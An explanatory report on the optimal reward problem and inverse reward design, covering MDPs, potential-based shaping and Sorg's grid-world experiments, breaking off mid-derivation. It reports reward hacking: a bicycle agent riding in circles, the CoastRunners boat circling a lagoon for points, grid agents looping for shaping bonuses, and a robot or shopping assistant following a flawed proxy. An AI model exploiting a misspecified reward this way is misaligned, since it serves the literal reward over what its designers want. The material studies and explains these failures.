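# The optimal reward problem and inverse reward design: two academic accounts of rewards that differ from what the designer wants

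## Reward functions and the gap between what is rewarded and what is wanted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The designer writes the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function. What it rewards may differ from what the designer wants, by accident or on purpose.

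Two lines of academic work use the same few ideas from reinforcement learning to study this difference from opposite directions. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto introduced the optimal reward problem in 2009. They asked which reward function makes a limited agent serve its designer best, and allowed that it might differ from the designer's own objective. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design in 2017. They treated a written reward as a possibly mistaken statement of intent, and tried to infer from it what the designer meant.

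### A small task, written out

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, uses a toy problem in which a bicycle has to get along a row of four positions to a goal at the far end. To turn this into something an algorithm can work on, the designer specifies five things:

- The states, meaning the situations the agent can be in. Here they are the four positions and the goal.
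- The actions. Here the agent can move one place forward or one place back.
- The transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. In the row, a move always works. In a larger grid task from the same slides, a move works with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the agent in a random direction.
- The reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number for going from state s to state s′ by action a. Here every move costs 1 (a reward of −1), except the last move into the goal, which pays 100.
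- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value. With γ = 1 it counts in full.

These five components make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. A policy is a function that gives the agent's action in each state. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … if the agent follows the policy from that state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

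In the row, with γ = 1, a bicycle that starts at the first position and goes straight to the goal collects −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. If it goes back one place and then forward again along the way, it collects 95. The optimal policy is to go forward from every position, which is also what anyone setting this task would want.

### One function, two jobs

The designer can add up an agent's rewards afterwards to grade its policy, and the learning algorithm uses the same rewards, step by step, to find a policy. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, points out that standard practice uses one function both to evaluate the agent and to guide it, which builds in the assumption that the agent's goals and the designer's goals should be the same.

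Textbook diagrams make the assumption easy to miss because they show the reward coming from the environment. Sorg notes that the environment rarely contains a critic that supplies suitable rewards. Designers build the critic along with the rest of the agent, so the reward function is a design choice. This report therefore uses two terms. The true objective is what the designer wants, expressed as a score (authors also call it the fitness, the objective reward or the true reward). The agent's reward is the function the agent is given.

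A designer might want the reward to differ from the objective. In chess, suppose the objective is to win as many games as possible. A reward for winning and a penalty for losing match that objective exactly, but they give the agent no feedback until the game ends, which makes learning hard. Sorg suggests that it might help to also reward the agent for capturing the opponent's queen. This would be a poor measure of performance, since a program could capture many queens and still lose, but it may be a good way to guide learning.

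In Sorg's other example, a designer penalizes an agent driving a car for crashing and rewards it for arriving, then finds it driving on the shoulder because the reward included no penalty for that. Here too the agent's reward differs from the true objective, but this designer believed they were the same. Sorg sets this second kind of problem aside and assumes for the rest of the thesis that designers understand their own preferences, which the next two cases suggest is a large assumption.

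### Two agents that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Because the second task required the agent to balance and navigate at the same time, they used reward shaping, adding extra rewards for steps in the right direction. At first the agent gained reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned back, so it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the place where it had started. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explained that "[s]uch behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function."

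The toy row reproduces the problem with small numbers. Klassen adds a bonus of 3 to every forward move except the last one into the goal, which still gives a reward of 100. A forward move now gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so one step forward and one step back gives a net reward of 1. Going straight to the goal gives a total of 106. Moving back and forth gives 1 per lap, so with γ = 1 and no time limit, its total eventually passes 106 and keeps growing.

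Suppose Φ(s) measures how close state s is to the goal, and an agent receives a bonus equal to every increase in Φ but no penalty for a decrease. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) show in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that the bonus for one lap of any closed loop is half the sum of the absolute changes in Φ, because the increases and decreases cancel. The bonus is therefore positive on any loop where Φ varies. They also tested such a bonus on 9 × 9 grids where the agent has to find the one opening in a wall or a line of lava. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever would give about 2.0 in discounted bonus, while reaching the goal gives at most 1 in task reward. None of the 20 agents trained with this kind of bonus learned the task.

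The better-known case is an agent trained to play the video game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing a boat race quickly, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

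In both cases the learning algorithm worked, and the agents controlling the bicycle and the boat collected a lot of reward. The failure is visible only when their behavior is judged by a different score, the true objective.

### Paying for progress without paying for laps

A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Their answer is to make the agent pay back on the way down whatever it earned on the way up. The designer picks a potential Φ, a number for each state, and adds to the original reward R the term

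F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. With γ = 1 it is simply the change in potential, and over any path the terms telescope:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The terms for all the intermediate states cancel, so the sum is zero if the path ends where it began.

In the row, Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. The reward for a forward move is still −1 + 3 = 2, but the reward for a backward move is now −1 − 3 = −4. The lap that gave a bonus of 3 under the bicycle scheme now gives a bonus of 3 − 3 = 0, so its total reward is −2, as in the original task. The straight ride totals 106 and the ride with one detour 104, compared with 97 and 95 originally. Every route from the first position to the goal gains the same 9 points, so their order does not change.

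The general proof is short. Write Q(s, a) for the total that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which defines the worth of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best next action:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

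Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the task with reward R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action there stays the best. This means the shaped and original tasks have the same optimal policies. If γ = 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state (in the row, a small chance of slipping forward from each position would be enough). If γ is below 1, the total shaping reward around a loop is no longer exactly zero, but it still depends only on where the loop starts and how long it takes, and the proof still holds.

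Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the MDP, adding any reward that lacks the potential form may yield suboptimal policies. They traced some well-known shaping "bugs" to such rewards. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical result also requires the potential to stay fixed during training.

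The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, R. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe the boat's points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy, which would make the boat another example of the bicycle's problem. But in OpenAI's own account, the points were the game's score, and the score was the whole reward. If this is right, there was no correct original reward for potential-based shaping to preserve. If circling the lagoon was optimal for the score, it would stay optimal even if a designer added a potential-based bonus for progress round the course. The 1999 method works for a designer who has already written down the right objective and wants to make it easier to learn.

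The result also assumes an agent that can reach the optimal policy, and it is about which policies are best in a task. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, for instance by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the task, without changing which policy is optimal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates come from the potential, so the potential acts as a first guess, which may be poor.

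Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how shaping with different potentials affected learning. One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. For the theorem to hold, the potential must be zero in every state that ends an attempt, and falling into lava ends an attempt. Halfway along the path, a step into the lava therefore earned a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best ordinary step towards the goal earned about +0.12. The total shaping reward over an attempt is the same for a death as for a success, so dying is never optimal, as the theorem requires. But early in training, deaths in lava more than doubled. On the lava task, this potential did not detectably speed up learning compared with no shaping, whereas one based on the shortest path around the obstacle did help. Even the shortest-path version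 failed in some runs on the wall task, where agents that could see only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid got stuck in loops and never learned, although by the theorem they had nothing to gain from looping.

Real agents have limited sight, memory, computing power and time to learn. Sorg found that even the best potential-based rewards are suboptimal for some agents and environments, because designers generally define these rewards from the task and the objective without considering the agent that will use them.

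### Tool or fault

Three terms, often used loosely, describe what can go wrong. Reward misspecification is an unintended mismatch between the agent's reward and the true objective. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A student who copies homework is also gaming a specification. Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the agent exploits a reward function or a reward signal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to a navigation agent that loops around one checkpoint to collect its bonus, much like the earlier bicycle example.

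The word "unintended" matters in the first definition because a designer can also make a reward differ from the objective on purpose. The designer of the chess program added the queen bonus to help an agent that could not learn well from wins and losses alone, while the researchers who trained the boat discovered that its score differed from what they wanted by watching the boat catch fire. The optimal reward problem treats such a difference as a tool and concerns how to choose it well, whereas inverse reward design treats it as a fault and concerns how to detect and undo it.

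## The optimal reward problem: choosing a reward to suit a limited agent

### Where rewards come from

An animal learns from reward much as a program does, but no designer writes the animal's reward function. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what takes the designer's place. Reinforcement learning theory works with almost any reward function, so it doesn't determine what makes one better than another.

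Their answer draws on evolution, which favours animals that reproduce successfully. They call this success fitness. It is measured over a whole life, so the result comes too late to guide the animal's behaviour. Instead, the animal learns from moment to moment through signals in its brain that make some things pleasant and others painful. It inherits these signals from ancestors whose signals led them to behave in ways that left descendants. The signals act as the animal's reward, which can look quite different from fitness.

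*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the same idea by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reviews evidence from psychology that they do differ. Clark Hull's influential drive theory traced all behaviour to needs such as hunger and thirst, or to things an animal had learned to associate with satisfying them. But rhesus monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any prize, and hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring helps meet their other needs. Singh and colleagues conclude that exploring is rewarding from the start because it helped earlier generations survive and reproduce. In machine learning, a reward for activity that does not itself count towards the true objective is called an intrinsic reward.

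The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argued in 2006 that evolution made animals want intermediate things, such as food and sex, because animals don't fully understand how the world works. For a creature that did, the best thing to want would be as many descendants as possible. Sorg uses another of their examples, the fear of snakes, which persists even when people hear that a particular snake is harmless. People are bad at telling snakes apart and may not survive a mistake, so a fear of all snakes serves them better than a fear of only dangerous ones. The optimal reward problem applies the same reasoning to programs.

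### The problem stated exactly

Sorg replaces evolution with a designer who has one agent to build and writes the problem as

R* = argmax_{R ∈ 𝓡} E[U(h)], where h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩.

The symbols mean the following:

- R is a candidate for the agent's reward, and 𝓡 is the set of candidates that the designer is willing to consider.
- G(R) is the agent with R as its reward function. G stands for everything else about the agent, such as its learning algorithm, its memory and how far ahead it plans.
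- M is the environment.
- h is a history, the full sequence of observations and actions that results when G(R) acts in M. Chance plays a part, so h varies from run to run.
- U(h) is the true objective, a single score for the complete history. In the evolutionary version it is fitness.
- E is the average over the histories that could occur, and argmax picks the candidate for which this average is highest.

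The reward R does not appear in U, so it affects the score only through what the agent does. A candidate's resemblance to the true objective therefore has no direct effect on its score. The best reward also depends on the agent G, so two agents in the same environment, built for the same designer, may need different rewards.

Singh and colleagues define the problem over a set of environments and average the score over those too, since a species has to cope with many. Sorg shows that this is equivalent to the single-environment version, because a set of environments can be treated as one environment that begins with a random draw. Both versions involve two nested searches. The outer search compares rewards by the lives they lead to, and the inner search is the agent's learning during one life.

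If the candidate set includes R_O, the conventional reward that copies the true objective, then R* is guaranteed to do at least as well as R_O, because R* has the best score in the set. This result requires almost no assumptions about the agent, and it holds even if the agent discounts later rewards and the designer does not.

This guarantee is easy to prove but weak. The gain may be zero, and the guarantee applies only to the best reward in the candidate set, which a practical search may miss. It also assumes that the designer can score any history correctly. The case for designing rewards this way therefore depends on experiments that show how large the gain can be and when it appears.

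### Thirst, boxes and play

The 2009 experiments use a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for every state and action. After each step, the agent moves one entry a little towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one. Singh and colleagues scored each candidate reward at the best learning rate and exploration rate they tried for it, so that no candidate lost because of unsuitable settings.

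In the Hungry-Thirsty task, one corner of the grid has food and another has water, and the locations vary from one life to the next. A life lasts 75,000 steps. Eating relieves hunger for a single step, and fitness goes up by one for every step without hunger. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, or after about ten steps on average. Each candidate reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and the researchers tried 3,240 candidates.

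The best candidate reward gives 1.0 if the agent is thirsty but not hungry, 0.5 if it is neither, −0.01 if it is only hungry and −0.05 if it is both hungry and thirsty. The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the difference that matters is the one between the last two values, which acts as a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every candidate that beat the best copy of the true objective also had a thirst penalty. The score was highest with a penalty of 0.04 and fell quickly when the penalty was smaller or larger. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life, but they rewarded this so heavily that the agent did not eat often enough.

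With unlimited time, a reward for eating would have been enough. Q-learning eventually works out that drinking makes eating possible, because the value of food spreads back through the table from each state to the one before. But this takes many visits, and the agent has a single lifetime in which to learn. With a thirst penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately, wherever the water is. The need to drink is common to all these environments, so the penalty builds it in and leaves the agent to learn the route, which varies.

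A designer can copy the true objective in more than one way. The reward could be 1 for a step without hunger and 0 otherwise, or the designer could subtract a small constant from both numbers. Both versions rank outcomes the same way, but in this task the version with 0 did very badly, probably because the agent's table starts with values near zero. With a small negative reward for hunger, every action the agent has tried soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't, so the agent explores. These papers therefore use the best copy of the objective, including the best constant, as the baseline for comparison.

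The second task, Boxes, puts a box in each of two corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the food escapes unless the agent eats it then. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal raises fitness by one. The researchers tried 54,000 candidate rewards, which depend on whether the agent is hungry and on the state of each box.

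In one version of the task, a life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000. The agent can't raise its fitness during that first half, so a reward that copies the objective stays constant. The best reward gives −0.01 when the agent is hungry and one box is half-open, and −0.05 in the other hungry states. This gives the agent a small relative bonus for opening boxes, whether or not they contain food. By the time food appears, the agent has already learned where the boxes are and how to open them, and its fitness then climbs at a nearly constant rate. An agent whose reward copies the objective only starts learning that boxes lead to food once the food appears.

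Singh and colleagues also list the best reward for a shorter life of 10,000 steps in which the boxes always contain food. The bonus for a half-open box is positive in this case, at 0.1 if the other box is closed and 0.2 if it is open, while a meal earns between 0.3 and 0.7. A meal earns the most when both boxes are open, which encourages the agent to use both. Walking from one box to the other takes less than ten steps on average and an open box stays open for about ten, so alternating yields more food than waiting at one. Agents with the best reward alternated, while agents with the best copy of the objective mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

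An observer who watched the agent open empty boxes for 10,000 steps might call it play. Singh and colleagues specified a score that counts meals, and the search found a reward for handling boxes. They did not set out a theory of play or write a curiosity bonus by hand, but they did choose the features a reward could depend on, and they included the state of the boxes so that a reward could encourage playing with them. The search selected this kind of intrinsic reward from the options those features allowed, and set its size.

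On this view, intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded activity leads to fitness. Eating does so almost at once in these tasks, while play does so only after a long chain of events. Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that all reward signals arise inside the agent, and that most depend on conditions both inside and outside it. The pleasure of food, for example, depends on the food and on how hungry the animal is. They therefore reject the view that extrinsic rewards come from outside the agent and intrinsic ones from inside.

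### When the best reward reverses the designer's ranking

In Hungry-Thirsty and Boxes, the best reward adds to the objective but still favours eating above all else. The best reward can also contradict the objective, as it does in Sorg's Fish-or-Bait task.

The grid again has 36 squares and some barriers. One corner has an endless supply of worms and another has an endless supply of fish. The agent can eat the worms, or it can pick one up, carry it past the barriers and use it as bait to catch and eat a fish. A worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish is worth 1.0. Eating a worm at every step earns 0.04 per step, so fishing is better if the round trip takes fewer than 25 steps. But fishing is much harder to learn, because the agent has to carry the worm all the way without eating it, and one action in ten is chosen at random.

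Sorg varied the horizon, the number of steps in the agent's life, from 1,000 to 50,000, and searched separately for the best reward at each one. A candidate reward gives one number for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm and one for neither. The comparison was with the true objective plus whatever constant worked best at that horizon. The best rewards fall into three ranges:

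| Horizon | Reward for worms | Reward for fish | Why it suits the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 steps | Slightly positive | Zero | The agent cannot learn to fish in time |
| 12,000 to 25,000 steps | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | It could learn to fish, but too late to profit |
| 26,000 steps and above | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | It has time to learn and then to profit |

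In the middle range, the reward reverses the designer's ranking of the two foods. The designer values a fish 25 times as highly as a worm, but scores highest when the reward penalizes eating fish, because this keeps the agent from spending its short life learning to fish when it will barely use the skill. Above 26,000 steps, the penalty for eating worms has a similar purpose, as it stops the agent from eating its bait.

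The optimal reward beat the best copy of the objective at every horizon. The difference was small up to 25,000 steps. It rose sharply at 26,000, because the agent with the optimal reward switched to fishing at that horizon, while the agent with the true objective did not switch until 40,000. From 40,000 on, both fished, and the agent with the optimal reward led by about 450 points, or 450 fish, because it learned sooner.

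The switching point also depends on the agent. Sorg raised the agent's share of random actions without changing the environment or the designer's preferences. This made it harder to carry a worm without eating it, and the best reward kept favouring worms up to longer horizons than before.

### Bounded and unbounded agents

The agents in these tasks all run out of time. Sorg claims more generally that a separate reward helps because the agent is bounded, whether in time, planning, memory or how it represents the world. He compares four agents: two bounded and two unbounded, with one of each kind given the true objective as its reward and the other given the optimal reward.

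The numbers in the next table come from one of his tests, in which a simulated bird looks for a worm at the ends of three corridors. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird cannot see the worm until they are on the same square. The score is the average number of worms eaten per step.

| | Bounded agent | Unbounded agent |
|---|---|---|
| True objective as reward | 0.0000086 | 0.1153 |
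| Optimal reward | 0.0745 | No higher than 0.1153 |

Moving right adds to the agents the designer can choose from, and moving down adds to the rewards, so by definition neither move can lower the score. In the right-hand column, moving down makes no difference, because an unbounded agent, in Sorg's sense, is already the best possible rule for turning histories into actions, as judged by the true objective. A bounded agent with its optimal reward therefore scores at least as well as it would with the true objective, but no better than an unbounded agent. How much of the gap between those two scores the optimal reward closes depends on the task.

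In the corridors it closes about 65 percent of the gap. The bounded agent can plan any distance ahead, but it treats its current observation as a complete description of the world. It learns from experience how often a corridor contains a worm, but ignores the fact that it just looked there and found nothing. With the true objective as its reward, it gets stuck checking the same place repeatedly. Singh and colleagues report the same task with lives of 10,000 steps. With the true objective as its reward, this agent ate about 1 worm on average, while an agent that moved at random ate about 60. With the best reward, the planning agent ate about 409.

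That reward is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on a bonus for novelty. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. An action repeated immediately earns no bonus, while one last taken ten steps ago earns a bonus of 0.9. The agent's model of the world is as wrong as before, but the bonus makes it visit the corridors systematically, much as a better-informed agent would. The unbounded agent in the table remembers which corridors it has checked and needs no bonus.

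Sorg also varied the limit directly. In a second version of the task the agent can see the worm, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is farther away than that, every plan looks equally worthless and it moves at random. The longest walk to a worm takes a plan of eight steps. Sorg searched for the best mixture of the eating reward and the novelty bonus at each planning depth from 0 to 9:

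- At depth 0 the agent does not plan at all, so no reward can influence it and the gain is zero.
- At the depths in between, the best reward helps, and in some cases is worth at least two extra steps of planning.
- At depth 8 and above the agent can always see a way to the worm. The true objective already leads to the best possible behaviour, and the gain is zero again.

Sorg expects that with other kinds of limits, too, a designed reward helps most when an agent is capable enough to act on it but still needs it.

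Sorg tested whether rewards found by searching are too closely fitted to a single task to be useful elsewhere, using an agent whose model of the world is wrong in one place. In the Dark Room task, the agent cannot tell apart two squares in the middle of the grid. With the true objective, it keeps walking in and out of the same side of the room, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward gives the agent credit for eating, a small bonus for trying new things and a heavy penalty for being in places where its predictions often fail. An unbounded agent would probably walk straight through the dark room, but with this reward the limited agent walks around it. It eats 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 under the true objective and 0.0903 for the best possible route that avoids the room.

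Sorg took the reward he had found in the Dark Room and used it unchanged in Windy World, where a strong fan blows the agent off course in a way its model cannot represent. The agent scored 0.0782, close to the 0.0806 it scored with the reward found for Windy World itself and more than twice the 0.0335 it scored with the true objective. A version with the weights rounded to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 worked well in both places. These are two small grids with similar layouts, so the evidence is modest, but it fits the theory that the reward corrects for a weakness the agent carries from one task to the next.

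Designers can sometimes derive such a correction mathematically. Before every action, an ideal learner would consider how much it might find out and how useful that knowledge would be later, but this calculation is far too long to carry out. Sorg instead proposed an agent that plans using only its average guess about the environment and receives a bonus that depends on how uncertain it is about the result of each action. He proved a bound on how many steps such an agent needs before it performs nearly optimally with high probability. The proof does not show that the bonus is the optimal reward, and designers still have to determine by experiment how heavily to weight it.

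### Why this is more than reward shaping

A sceptic could say that the optimal reward problem is a new name for choosing a good shaping reward. Programmers were adding helpful rewards long before 2009, and the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell had already identified which ones leave the best policy unchanged.

Singh and colleagues reply that leaving the best policy unchanged does little for an agent that will never reach it. The first guess that a potential supplies also fades as the agent learns. In Boxes, a shaping bonus for opening boxes would have to last through 10,000 steps without food to be useful. In the corridors with hidden worms, the agent needs to keep exploring for its whole life, and they argue that shaping cannot produce such a lasting change.

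Sorg makes the comparison precise for agents that plan. Suppose an agent considers plans of H steps, from its present state s₀ to some final state s_H, and receives a potential-based bonus with potential Φ. The shaping terms telescope as before, and the total for a plan is

(original reward over the H steps) + γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

Every plan starts from s₀, so the last term is the same for all of them and cannot affect the choice. The rest of the bonus adjusts for the state in which the plan ends. Chess programs have long made the same kind of adjustment when they look a few moves ahead and then estimate how good the resulting position is. If two plans of equal length start and end in the same states but take different routes, a potential-based bonus adds the same amount to both totals, whereas an ordinary reward can add different amounts.

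Whether that freedom is useful depends on the agent's limits. If the agent's only limit is that it stops planning too soon, shaping can make up for this by adding an estimate of the value of everything that comes afterwards. With the true value of each state as the potential, the agent chooses perfectly, and Sorg accepts that no other reward can do better. His test with visible worms used a planner of this kind, so it shows that a designed reward can beat the true objective, but not that it can beat shaping. However, someone must already have solved the task to provide the ideal potential, which isn't necessary for the novelty bonus.

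Many practical planners also make errors while planning. One method Sorg tested, Sparse Sampling, draws a few possible outcomes of each action at random, in his case two, instead of considering them all. Some plans then look better than they are because the draws were lucky, and the planner tends to pick these. The errors arise at every step of the plan, so a correction at the end cannot remove them. Sorg used mazes of 25 squares with eight pits, in which one move in five slips sideways. He optimised unrestricted and potential-based rewards with the same algorithm. The unrestricted rewards led to better results at every planning depth and came close to producing the best possible behaviour. Even when the potential was the true value of each state, the agent did worse planning three steps ahead than planning one.

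He found the same with UCT, a widely used planner that simulates many possible futures and averages the results. Its early simulations include many poor choices, which lower the averages for good actions. In mazes without slipping, where each move has a fixed outcome, unrestricted rewards again led to nearly optimal behaviour, whether the agent planned 5 or 15 steps ahead. Potential-based rewards did worse with 15 steps than with 5.

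The results for the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, are more mixed. Sorg let one UCT player improve its reward over 50,000 games against a fixed opponent. The unrestricted and potential-based rewards used the same 64 features, one for each square of the board. When the players looked 2 moves ahead, unrestricted rewards had no advantage. At 16 moves, unrestricted rewards beat every potential-based alternative. At 32 moves, the best rewards of the two kinds did not differ significantly. Sorg suspects that 100 simulated games per move were too few for such long plans and that the errors became too large for either kind of reward to correct, but he did not test this.

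### The reward as a setting of the agent

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook advises designers to use rewards to tell a robot what to achieve, not how to achieve it. Barto also co-wrote the 2009 paper, and Singh and colleagues return to this advice in their longer paper. They write that it remains sensible for anyone who adds rewards by hand, and cite the bicycle that rode in circles as an example of what can go wrong. Their own rewards do contain knowledge about how to succeed, such as the fact that drinking helps. But they chose those rewards by testing thousands of candidates against the true objective and discarding the ones that scored badly, which would have included any that led the agent in circles.

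Sorg shows that a reward can specify how the agent should act in as much detail as the designer likes. For any policy, the designer can give the agent a reward of 0 when it does what the policy prescribes and −1 when it does anything else. An agent that plans even one step ahead will then follow the policy exactly, whatever it believes about the world. At the other extreme, a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere leaves the agent to work out how to get there. The rewards in the experiments lie in between, and the weaker the agent, the more guidance the best reward tends to contain. In this account, the reward function is one more setting of the agent, like its learning rate, and the designer records their wishes separately, in U.

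Sorg argues for adjusting the reward rather than changing the agent's behaviour directly because rewards carry over better to new environments. An instruction to turn left at a certain square is useless in a different maze, but an agent rewarded for novelty can work out what is novel there. The results from the Dark Room and Windy World support this on a small scale.

Searching for a good reward can take a lot of computation. In Boxes, Singh and colleagues averaged each candidate's score over 200 sampled environments, which for 54,000 candidates comes to more than ten million simulated lifetimes. Sorg acknowledges that his comparisons leave out the computation used to find the reward, and he leaves it to future work to ask whether the agent would do better if it used that computing power itself. In the corridors with visible worms it might, since an agent that can plan eight steps ahead doesn't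 need a special reward.

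## Inverse reward design: treating the written reward as evidence of intent

In Sorg's account, the designer knows exactly what they want and picks a reward to make up for the agent's limits. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps most of this set-up but assumes the designer is limited instead, and makes mistakes when turning what they want into a reward function. The agent has to allow for those mistakes.

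### A reward written for one place and used in another

Alice, the engineer in the paper's running example, wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet mostly lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise them and writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Later the robot comes to lava, which she never considered. The perception system has no category for lava, so its output is meaningless. The reward depends on that output, so it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive into the lava.

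*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a more everyday example. A designer is building an assistant that buys plane tickets. She likes cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward function counts only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty of 5 per stop, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one while she was watching, and the next time it shops, it buys one.

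Both designers tested their rewards, and the tests went well. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Hadfield-Menell described how a company might build household robots in the same way. The company fills a warehouse with mock homes, and its engineers adjust the reward until the robots behave well there. The final reward suits the warehouse. It may also suit other homes, but the engineers have much less evidence for that.

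The 2017 paper's central assumption is that the better a proxy reward's resulting behaviour is by the true objective in the training environment, the more likely a designer is to choose that proxy. The proxy doesn't have to resemble the true objective or work in any other environment.

Alice's training environment had no lava, so a reward function with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote, and she would have been equally happy with it. Her choice therefore gives no information about whether she minds lava. According to *Deep Safety*, the Future of Life Institute's report on the conference where the paper appeared, the robot treats lava-avoiding, lava-indifferent and lava-seeking rewards as equally likely. Alice's choice does give information about grass, because the training environment had plenty of it and the robot's behaviour depended on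 how much she penalised it.

People interpret speech in a similar way. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Formal models of this reasoning start with a listener who takes every word literally. A speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a second listener works out what the speaker probably meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the designer in the place of the speaker. Their robot corresponds to the second listener, while a robot that simply maximises the proxy corresponds to the literal one.

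### The reward design problem and its inverse

The paper defines a reward design problem by four things:

- r*, the true objective.
- M̃, the training environment, which is an MDP without its reward function.
- R̃, the set of proxy rewards the designer could write.
- π(· | r̃, M̃), a model of the agent, which gives the probability of each possible course of behaviour in M̃ if the agent's reward is r̃.

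The designer has to choose a proxy r̃ from R̃ so that the resulting behaviour scores well under r*. This problem is close to the optimal reward problem, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit its definition to Singh and colleagues. But the designer in inverse reward design solves it only approximately.

In the inverse problem, the agent knows the proxy, the training environment, the set of proxies and the model of its own behaviour, but not r*. It also has a set of possible true rewards, R, and has to infer which one the designer intended. Several candidates may fit the evidence equally well, so the agent assigns a probability to each.

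On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell described inverse reward design as a game with two turns. The human sees the training environment and writes a proxy reward. The robot then goes to a new environment, which the human couldn't foresee, and tries to do what the human would want there. The robot can do better than following the proxy literally only by knowing which environment the human wrote it for.

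### Working back from the proxy

The method assumes that every reward function is a weighted sum of features. A trajectory ξ is one complete run through the environment, and φ(ξ) lists its features, such as the number of steps and the number of grass squares it crosses. A list of weights w, one for each feature, defines the reward function. The total reward for the trajectory is w·φ(ξ), the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight.

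The derivation begins with the designer's prediction of what the robot will do. Given proxy weights w̃, the designer expects it to favour trajectories that score well under the proxy, though not perfectly:

π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(w̃·φ(ξ)).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". A trajectory that scores one point higher is e times as likely, or about 2.7 times.

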